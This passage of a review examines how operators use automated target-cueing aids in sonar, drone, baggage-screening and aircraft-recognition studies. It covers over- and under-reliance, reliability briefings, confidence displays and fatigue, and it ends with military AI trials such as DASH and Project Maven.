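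Operators may also judge an aid by its mistakes on easy targets. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Madhavan and colleagues in which people trusted and relied on an aid less when it missed easy targets, even though it made no mistakes on the difficult ones, where they needed it most.

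### Harm from cues that the operator rejects

A wrong cue can also do harm by sending the operator to the wrong place. In principle, the harm is small, because looking first at a wrongly marked object adds only one inspection to the search. The harm is much greater if the operator stops searching there, as in attentional tunnelling, or if a drone passes over so quickly that the operator has time for only two or three looks.

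Looking harder at the wrong place can also produce false reports. The students in Kunar's study reported cancers in healthy mammograms more often when the software had put a box on the image. The box may have led them to examine closely tissue that happened to resemble a mass, or they may have just trusted the software.

Checking alerts also takes time, though it is usually worthwhile when searching is the operator's only task. At five seconds a tile, an operator who checks the tile aid's alerts finds a target about every 33 seconds, compared with about every eight minutes when searching all the tiles. An aid could have far more false alarms than this and still be worth checking. The lost time becomes a serious problem when the operator has a deadline, or when false alarms keep interrupting another task.

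Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show how a deadline can make even the better of two decision makers a liability. Suppose that a person is right 60% of the time alone and an aid is right 70% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, without being able to tell good from bad. After rejecting advice, the person has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right in

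0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%

of cases, which is worse than either alone. The person would do better by always accepting the advice or by never looking at it. The drop from 60% to 40% is an assumption, and the harm depends on it. If considering the advice took no time, the pair would be right in 65% of cases.

Lehner and colleagues also show that a poor aid can help someone who recognises its mistakes. If the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the person accepts 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad advice, the two together are right in 68% of cases, even with the same loss of time. The volunteers who searched radar images could recognise the aid's mistakes on open ground, but were much less able to do so among trees.

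## Does it help to tell operators how reliable a cue is, or to change how it is shown?

People follow poor aids too often and good ones not often enough, so an obvious remedy is to tell them how good the aid is. Designers can give operators the aid's error rates beforehand or show a confidence estimate with each mark. They can also make the marks less conspicuous, hoping operators will notice more of the rest of the scene.

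In experiments, telling people how reliable an aid is has often changed how readily they follow it, but has seldom made them better at detecting targets. Softer marks did not help soldiers in a simulated guard task. Most of these measures concern objects the aid has marked, so they give operators little help with targets it has missed.

### Mines on the seafloor

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people from Dalhousie University in Canada search sonar images for mines. They completed two blocks of images unaided and two with a simulated aid that drew a rectangle around suspected mines. The aid's threshold differed between the aided blocks, but its d′ stayed at about 2 and its reliability at 83%.

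| Per 100 images, 50 with a mine | Lower false alarm rate | Higher false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| PPV | 87% | 79% |
| NPV | 80% | 88% |

Before each aided block, the researchers told one group which false alarm rate to expect and told the other group nothing. Neither group learned during these blocks whether its answers were right.

The informed group trusted the aid more, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers did not measure trust in the aid before the briefing, so the groups may have differed from the start. The false alarm rate itself made no difference to trust. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion says that false alarms reduced the uninformed group's trust, but the results show no such effect.)

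Uninformed participants' reliance on the aid changed between blocks. They were more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms, while informed participants were about equally willing in both blocks. Knocton and colleagues consider the informed group's consistency an advantage, because mines were equally common in both blocks.

It was probably not much of an advantage. Taken at face value, the reported averages imply that participants found only about two thirds of the mines and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Since half of the images contained mines, they would have done better to report mines more often. The uninformed group's shift was therefore in the right direction, but it amounted to only about four more mines in every hundred.

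The briefing, as printed in the paper, also had two errors. Participants heard that 24% or 12% of trials would have a false alarm, but those were percentages of the empty images, so the true figures were 12% and 6% of trials. The wording also paired the higher false alarm rate with fewer mines detected, when the aid with that rate detected more. Anyone who believed this had good reason to be wary of the alerts, which may be why the informed group did not shift.

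Being informed did not reliably improve detection. Participants were right on 70% of images in their first unaided block and 84% in their second, compared with 81% and 82% with the aid. The aid alone would have been right on 83%. Knocton and colleagues found that sensitivity was significantly lower with the higher false alarm rate than in the second unaided block. But participants improved a great deal with practice, so it is hard to tell how much the aid helped or harmed them.

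In a 2023 follow-up, 50 students received advice from an automated aid and a supposed human "co-commander" whose answers the researchers had programmed. The aid was about 70% reliable, and its errors were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly misses for the other. Trust in the aid fell over the session by about the same amount in both groups. But students whose aid mostly missed mines trusted the co-commander more, and only they became more confident in themselves. They may have noticed mines that the aid had missed and credited themselves and their partner.

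These two experiments suggest that people do not automatically distrust an aid whose errors are mostly false alarms. They are weaker evidence about an aid whose alerts are nearly all false, because the PPV differed by only eight percentage points between the two blocks of the first experiment, and participants in both experiments got no feedback about which alerts were wrong.

### Which figure should operators get?

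People find some descriptions of an aid's accuracy more useful than others. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested three descriptions on 60 students, who did the same joystick and photograph-checking tasks as Schuler and Yang's students. Schuler later reanalysed the data. The table shows results from the second half of the session with the less reliable of two aids. All three groups had the same aid.

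| What students knew about the aid | Alerts accepted without checking | Silences accepted without checking | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% of its alerts and 92% of its silences are correct | 17% | 85% | 278 |
| 74% of all its answers are correct | 30% | 49% | 265 |
| It detects 87% of threats and stays silent in 69% of safe cases | 31% | 36% | 256 |

Students who knew the predictive values sensibly checked most alerts and few silences. Those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates checked most of the silences too, although 92% of the silences were correct. Working out that figure from the rates requires combining them with the base rate, which people find difficult. Du and colleagues advise designers not to present hit and correct rejection rates directly.

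All of these students had some information, so the comparison can't show whether information is better than none. Schuler tested this with 78 students and an aid with a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%. One group got no figures, another got the predictive values as percentages, and a third got them as frequencies (the number correct out of a total). Everyone got feedback after each trial.

In the third quarter of the session, the informed groups accepted about 57% of alerts without checking, compared with 48% in the uninformed group. By the end, all three groups were at about 55%. Schuler concludes that informed students adjusted slightly faster. The evidence is weak because the groups' overall compliance did not differ significantly and the data for the uninformed group came from an earlier experiment. Total scores did not differ significantly either.

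The frequencies led more students to accept nearly every silence without checking. In the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students given frequencies did this, compared with 5 of those given percentages and 4 of those given no figures. This was not clearly an improvement, because a quarter of the silences were wrong.

Students in all three groups gave up some accuracy to do better with the joystick. In the uninformed group, accuracy on trials with an alert fell from 84% to 77% between the first and last quarters, while the average joystick score rose from 144 to 189. The informed groups made a similar trade, so the information did not cause it. Telling operators that an aid misses targets may not make them search more if another task seems a better use of their time.

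The figures may have added so little because feedback let students learn from experience how good the aid was. Operators in the field often never find out whether a mark was right, so a briefing could help them more. But the people searching for mines also had no feedback, and their briefing did not improve detection.

Because predictive values change with the base rate, figures from a trial could also badly mislead soldiers on patrol. The tile aid's PPV would be about 67% in a trial where one tile in ten contained a target, but only 2% on a patrol where one in a thousand did. The system could instead update the PPV using recent alerts that somebody had checked. To update the NPV, somebody would also have to check a sample of the cases where the system gave no alert.

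### Confidence in each cue

In theory, showing the software's score for each marked object should help more than a plain yes-or-no cue, but the participants who judged speckled images seemed to ignore such scores.

People sometimes use an aid's confidence ratings. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students an aid that recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw each recommendation rated "highly confident" (right on 90% of those trials) or "somewhat confident" (right on 60%).

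Students accepted more of the advice labeled highly confident, whether it was right or wrong. They rejected 64% of the wrong advice labeled highly confident and 74% of the wrong advice labeled somewhat confident. But students who saw the confidence labels were no better overall at telling right advice from wrong than students who did not.

The confidence labels could have helped only a little. By the reported averages, students were right on about 88% of the trials where the aid was highly confident, and would have been right on 90% if they had always followed its advice. They were right on about 82% of the other trials, the same as when they had practised alone. A student who followed all of the highly confident advice and decided alone on the other trials would have been right about 86% of the time, compared with the 85% that students achieved. Confidence labels might be more useful with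 an aid that is much better than the operator on some cases and much worse on others.

Showing how the aid had reached its recommendation did help. Students accepted more of the good advice and decided about a second faster, but they did not reject more of the bad advice. An image detector's recommendations may also be harder to explain this way, because a neural network does not work through a short list of factors such as fuel and travel time.

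*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested graded alarms in a task closer to target cueing. Graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for items such as knives and guns. One version of the aid labelled each bag "danger" or "safe", and another added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. Both versions also put a red rectangle around any item they detected.

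The graded labels made no significant difference when the aid was 70% or 80% reliable. At 90%, students did worse with them than with the simpler labels, with an average d′ of 1.87 compared with about 2.8. The aid's own d′ was 2.56, so students with the graded labels would have done better by copying its answers.

It is unclear why a little more information should do so much harm. Perhaps the uncertain labels made students doubt an aid they should have followed. There were only six students at each level of reliability, so the result needs repeating with many more people before anyone rejects graded alarms because of it.

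### Boxes, glows and threat readings

A bright box might hold a soldier's attention more than a soft glow. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* compared both kinds of mark with no marks. The 40 soldiers had to decide whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy, and also report a civilian who appeared in one of four windows.

The marks made no clear difference to how soon soldiers looked at the figure or how often they misidentified it. Soldiers let the figure come slightly closer before deciding with the box (25 metres on average) than with the glow (about 27 metres) or no marks (about 28 metres). They reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows, with no reliable overall difference between the displays.

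The marks could do little to help in this experiment because the figure was easy to find, always emerging from one of four places, and the marks did not indicate whether it was a friend. The experiment was also a weak test of tunnelling. Soldiers could expect the civilian, who appeared on about 80% of trials and was often close enough to the centre of view to be noticed without looking directly.

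Soldiers rated their frustration higher with the glow (45) than with no marks (36), however, and several said the glow made their eyes uncomfortable. The researchers had given it a grainy texture to imitate the limits of current headsets, and this texture may have made it flicker. A smoother glow might not have this problem, so the result does not rule out soft marks in general.

Two years later, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) used the same scenario to test a display of uncertainty in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. Above the box around the approaching figure, they showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. They analyzed data from 29 soldiers.

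Neither reading improved accuracy overall. The readings seemed to matter mainly when the camouflage pattern was clear but the figure started far away. An estimated 18% of soldiers' "enemy" decisions about such figures were wrong with only a box, compared with 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots.

Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the aid when a target is hard to see. If the difference is real, it is a serious harm, because a wrong "enemy" decision means treating a friend as a target. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the printed margin of error for the bar does not include the estimate.

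The reading became more accurate as the target approached, so soldiers who decided early may have relied on it when it was least accurate. A points system encouraged them to decide quickly, and they took an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds in the earlier experiment.

The display also gave soldiers an unrealistic advantage. The aid wrongly boxed some civilians, but only the real figure had a threat reading, so soldiers could tell the true box from the false ones by its reading. A working detector would give its false alarms readings too, so the experiment can't show whether displaying uncertainty helps people reject false alarms.

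### Targets without a mark

A confidence value on a box can help an operator decide what to do about that object, but it gives no information about an unboxed vehicle elsewhere in the image. Low confidence could draw more attention to the marked object, because the operator has to examine it for longer.

A confidence display can help with missed targets only if it covers the places where the aid gave no alert. Gardony and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which graded marks reduced attentional tunnelling. In that work, the aid put a ring around every item and coloured it according to the item's score, so even unlikely items carried some information.

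Zhou's "possible safe" label is another way to do this. In every 100 bags, 30 were dangerous, and the 80% reliable aid was set to miss 6 of them. Four of those six were among the 20 bags labelled "possible safe", and two were among the 42 labelled "safe". A screener with time for a second look could therefore start with the "possible safe" bags.

The tile aid could use faint marks in the same way. On average, it finds 9.0 of the 10 targets at its usual threshold and 9.9 at the very low threshold. If it put a faint mark on every tile that scored between these thresholds, it would mark about 225 tiles, containing about nine tenths of the targets it would otherwise miss. At five seconds each, checking them would take 19 minutes, compared with 79 minutes for all the unmarked tiles.

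Even so, 19 minutes is a long time to spend on 0.9 of a target, and hundreds of faint marks would clutter the display. Some targets would not get even a faint mark, since a detector trained only on vehicles may give a very low score to a person lying in the grass. Operators might benefit more from knowing which kinds of target the aid cannot mark than from a percentage, but neither Knocton and colleagues nor Schuler tested this.

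## Do the findings hold for military personnel and for systems now in use?

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and most of the aids were simulated. Soldiers train for the work and face worse consequences for mistakes, so they might use an aid more carefully. The earlier evidence is mixed. Military and civilian participants showed the same pattern of misses in the 1998 helmet-display experiment, but airport screeners rejected most false alarms, and air traffic controllers showed little sign of a cry-wolf effect.

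Newer studies suggest that military personnel accept fewer of an aid's mistakes than students or the public do, though it isn't clear that they benefit more from its correct advice. The bigger doubt is whether the findings apply to newer systems, because operators in most of the experiments could see everything the aid had searched, while some newer systems pass on only the targets that software has picked out. Published accounts of recent military trials also give far more detail about speed than about missed targets.

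### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The cadets took part in May 2025, and the public had done the same experiment in 2022.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most of their answers, a supposed teammate recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. Kahn and colleagues described the teammate as an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The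 advice was right about half the time under every description.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Easier trials with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Share of those trials in which they followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of those trials in which they "rejected" right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The text of the paper gives lower switching rates, 6.5% and 11.6%. On either count, the cadets switched a little over half as often.)

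The 3.9% and 9.0% seem low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and the public about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, experience with AI, and attitudes toward it.

The last row of the table probably counts some cadets as rejecting correct advice when their first answer was already correct. Four of the nine versions of a trial included an algorithm's advice, so cadets should have received it on about 236 × 5 × 4 ÷ 9, or 524, of the easier trials. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so their count must include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had nothing to switch, so the similar percentages are poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

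The public's practice score was also barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer, so the cadets may have switched less because they were better at recognising aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. AI chatbots became common between the two surveys, which may also have contributed to the difference. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains at least part of it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this.

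Because the advice was no better than chance, the cadets' reluctance to change their answers did not reduce their accuracy on average. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, the same reluctance would have made them miss many correct answers. Cadets did switch more often when the teammate was described as well tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, although the "well-tested" teammate was no more accurate.

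The experiment also differs considerably from target cueing. Participants did not have to search, because the aircraft was in plain view, and they gave an answer before they got any advice. A soldier who sees a box appear on a screen often has no opinion yet about what is inside it.

### Twenty-four hours awake with sonar images

Smith and colleagues tested 36 active-duty personnel on a task from their own job, searching sonar images from practice missions. All had formal training in finding threats on the seabed. The researchers had added ten targets to each set of images, including five of the type that participants were mainly looking for. In three of the four sessions, an aid drew a dashed circle around suspected targets of that type, and participants accepted or rejected each one.

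The sessions began at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, and participants did not sleep in between. Each participant worked without the aid once, in the first or second session.

| | No aid, rested | Aid, rested | Aid, after midnight | Aid, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
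| Aid's false alarms accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Aid's true cues rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Rested participants found no more targets with the aid than without it. Their detection didn't decline overnight, but Smith and colleagues don't attribute this to the aid. Nobody worked without it at night, and in an earlier study by the same group, trained operators had kept up their performance overnight without an aid.

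Participants did get worse at judging whether their detections were correct. Their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same, but their average confidence in false ones rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. On real missions, the Navy uses these ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. A tired crew could therefore find as many mines as a rested one but cause more effort to be wasted on harmless objects such as rocks.

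Trust in the aid also fell overnight, even though the aid had not changed and participants accepted its cues at about the same rate. Tiredness may not be the only reason, since by the last session participants had also seen many more of the aid's mistakes.

The sonar operators accepted about a quarter of the aid's false alarms, whereas people followed nearly four in five of the wrong arrows to the wrong toy blocks. Training probably accounts for some of that difference, but the sonar operators could also zoom in on an object and measure it, and they had up to three hours for each session.

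The averages show no sign of attentional tunnelling either. Rested participants rejected 22% of the true cues they saw and missed about 21% of the main targets overall, so they can't have missed unmarked targets much more often than marked ones. This is weak evidence, because each set of images had only five main targets and the aid marked most of them.

Smith and colleagues matched the aid's error rates to those of systems in use, which makes their experiment one of the most realistic on cueing. They could not publish the rates for security reasons, so readers can't calculate the aid's PPV or how much a perfect user would have gained from it.

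### Drone operators with a better or a worse aid

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified Army drone operators in the Army's own simulator. For an hour, they used a drone's camera to search a busy civilian area for a high-value target. Meanwhile, a simulated aid sent them the map coordinates of suspected armoured personnel carriers, and they had to look and report whether a vehicle was there. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% for the other half.

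The two groups gave similar answers on two standard trust questionnaires, but operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and said they were more willing to trust it over their own judgment when they were unsure. Wilson and colleagues had planned to test 34 people, but the pandemic cut recruitment short. With 11 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

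All sessions took place in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The most tired operators distinguished much more sharply between the good aid and the poor one than the least tired did, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that fatigue makes people more sensitive to an aid's accuracy. But the 22 operators were divided by aid and by three levels of fatigue, so each group had fewer than four people on average, and one or two unusual operators could have produced the result. Wilson and colleagues also report no detection scores, so we don't know whether the better aid helped anyone find more vehicles.

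### Searching a scene or approving nominated targets

The sonar operators could look at everything the aid had searched, as could all the participants in the experiments that Rein and colleagues analysed. The results may not apply when software does the searching and a person receives only a list of suspected targets. The Army's small drones with aided target recognition can work this way. Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), a company press release, announces underwater vehicles that automatically detect and classify objects on the seabed, with people reviewing the results.

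Someone who sees only nominated targets can reject a false alarm but cannot find a miss. Suppose that the software nominates a share h of the targets, and the reviewer approves a share a of those. Together they find a share

h × a,

which can never be more than h. A person who searches the whole scene with the software's marks also finds some share u of the unmarked targets, so the total is

h × a + (1 − h) × u.

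The difference depends greatly on the software's threshold. The next table shows results for the tile aid from the first section, assuming that both people approve every true mark and that the searcher finds 60% of the unmarked targets.

| Threshold | Targets found by approving nominations (of 10) | Targets found by searching with marks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| As in the example | 9.0 | 9.6 |
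| High | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Very high | 4.3 | 7.7 |

With the very high threshold, the reviewer finds fewer targets than the searcher would find without the aid, which is 6 out of 10 if unmarked targets are no harder to find than the rest. The 60% figure for unmarked targets is a guess, and the experiments on unmarked targets give some reason to think it would be lower when there are marks elsewhere. But at any figure above zero, a searcher using the aid would still find more targets than the reviewer.

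The students whose aid tended to miss gauge failures still caught nearly all of the failures it missed, because they could see the gauge themselves. Someone who reviews only the targets a system nominates would have caught none of its misses.

Reviewers also see the false alarms but never the misses, so they will naturally judge the software by its PPV and ask for a higher threshold. Raising the tile aid's threshold to the very high setting would remove almost all the false alarms, and the reviewers would probably think the system had become much better. The extra misses would go unnoticed unless someone searched the original imagery.

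However, software can search much more ground than people can. Suppose an unaided operator has time to search one valley and finds 6 of the 10 targets there. Software with the very high threshold that searches three such valleys will find about 13 of 30. A commander who wants to find as many targets as possible should prefer the software, but a squad about to walk through the first valley should prefer the operator, who finds more of the targets there. The squad is in particular danger if it assumes the valley is empty because the software has marked no targets on the map.

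Reviewing can also be hard if the system sends only a small picture of the nominated vehicle, because the reviewer can't see the surroundings that might reveal a mistake, such as a row of similar trucks parked beside it.

### Rare targets, haste and decoys

In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, fewer than 1% of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Smith and colleagues note that naval operators may search a whole set of sonar data that contains no threats, whereas every set in their experiment had ten targets.

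Even experts seem to miss rare targets. *The message matters* (2024), a study of computer-aided detection, cites estimates that 20–40% of cancers are missed at the first screening. It also cites research in which rarity contributed to misses by expert mammographers in a real clinic. The sonar operators' miss rate of about 21% would therefore probably be higher on a real mission.

Time pressure mostly adds misses. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), people judged 90.4% of simulated bags correctly under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for bags with a target and four for bags without one. An aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3% with it and 88.3% without it.

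In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), however, a simulated face recognition system improved participants' accuracy most when they were most rushed. They also followed its decisions more often then. This makes sense, because time pressure makes people less accurate but doesn't affect the software. The software was more accurate than the participants, and even with its help, they never did as well as it would have done alone.

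Rushed participants were no more likely to accept the system's errors, but the system made so few errors that the experiment might have missed an increase. The students in the simulated chemical plant went back to ignoring alarms when they had more to do, though only a tenth of those alarms were true. Hurried soldiers may well follow an accurate aid too readily and ignore an inaccurate one.

Soldiers also face opponents who want the software to fail, and none of the experiments described here included one. Camouflage lowers the hit rate, and decoys add false alarms. If an enemy puts ten dummy tanks into the tile example and the aid marks nine of them, the PPV falls only from 15% to 13% (9 true alerts out of 68), so an operator might not notice any change. But an operator can dismiss many of the usual false alarms at a glance, while a good dummy tank looks like a tank to people too, so human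 checking helps much less against decoys.

A detector's error rate changes with the scene, even without an enemy. Suppose that half of the tiles show open ground, where the tile aid's false alarm rate is 2%, and half show scrub, where it is 8%. If targets are equally common in both and the hit rate stays at 90%, the PPV is about 31% on open ground and 10% in scrub. The overall PPV is still 15%, so an operator who has learned that figure will trust the aid too little on open ground and too much in scrub. The volunteers who searched radar images had the most trouble with wrong boxes among trees, so the aid may be least reliable where operators have the most difficulty spotting its errors.

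In most experiments, the aid made errors at a steady rate, which participants could learn and keep using. A soldier on the move would have to keep relearning the rate as it changed.

### Evidence from trials and operations

The US Air Force has released figures from its DASH series, the 2025 trials of AI in battle management. The figures help show how fast such software is, but the trials tested planning, not target detection.

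In the second trial, software recommended weapons for targets that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software took less than ten seconds and was "on par" with people in accuracy. In one case, only 70% of its recommendations were valid, but a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%.

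Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran the trials, was more guarded. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the software proposed ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human crews took 16 minutes to propose three, but that not all of the software's proposals would have worked. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor matched to a target in cloudy weather.

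The third trial had more impressive results. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, that software drew up plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best system against typical human performance. The organisers also did not fully simulate the weather, which Claude had used to illustrate bad proposals in the second trial.

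The number of suggestions a machine makes may be the most important figure for the person who has to approve them. In the second trial, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. Nobody can check suggestions at that rate, so a person could examine only a few and would have to trust the software's choice of which ones to show. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in another battle-management trial, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers the latest DASH experiment.

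Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses software to find people and vehicles in drone video and other imagery, is much closer to target cueing. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that about 20 people in an Army corps used Maven's system to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. We can't tell from this saving in staff how many of the nominated targets were wrong or how many real targets the software missed.

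Press reports, including one in Newsweek in November 2026, list over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, earlier that year. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November, so the strike can't yet be used as evidence about cueing.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an older case, drawing on a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and severed the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers going home from work. The US military rejected his claim.

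If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, as a cueing aid is supposed to do. People still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the men inside were a threat. Most cueing experiments would score such a detection as a hit, because in the laboratory an object either is a target or is not, and the experimenter knows which.

Shabibi also looked at strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, so outside researchers can't compare aided strikes there with unaided ones.
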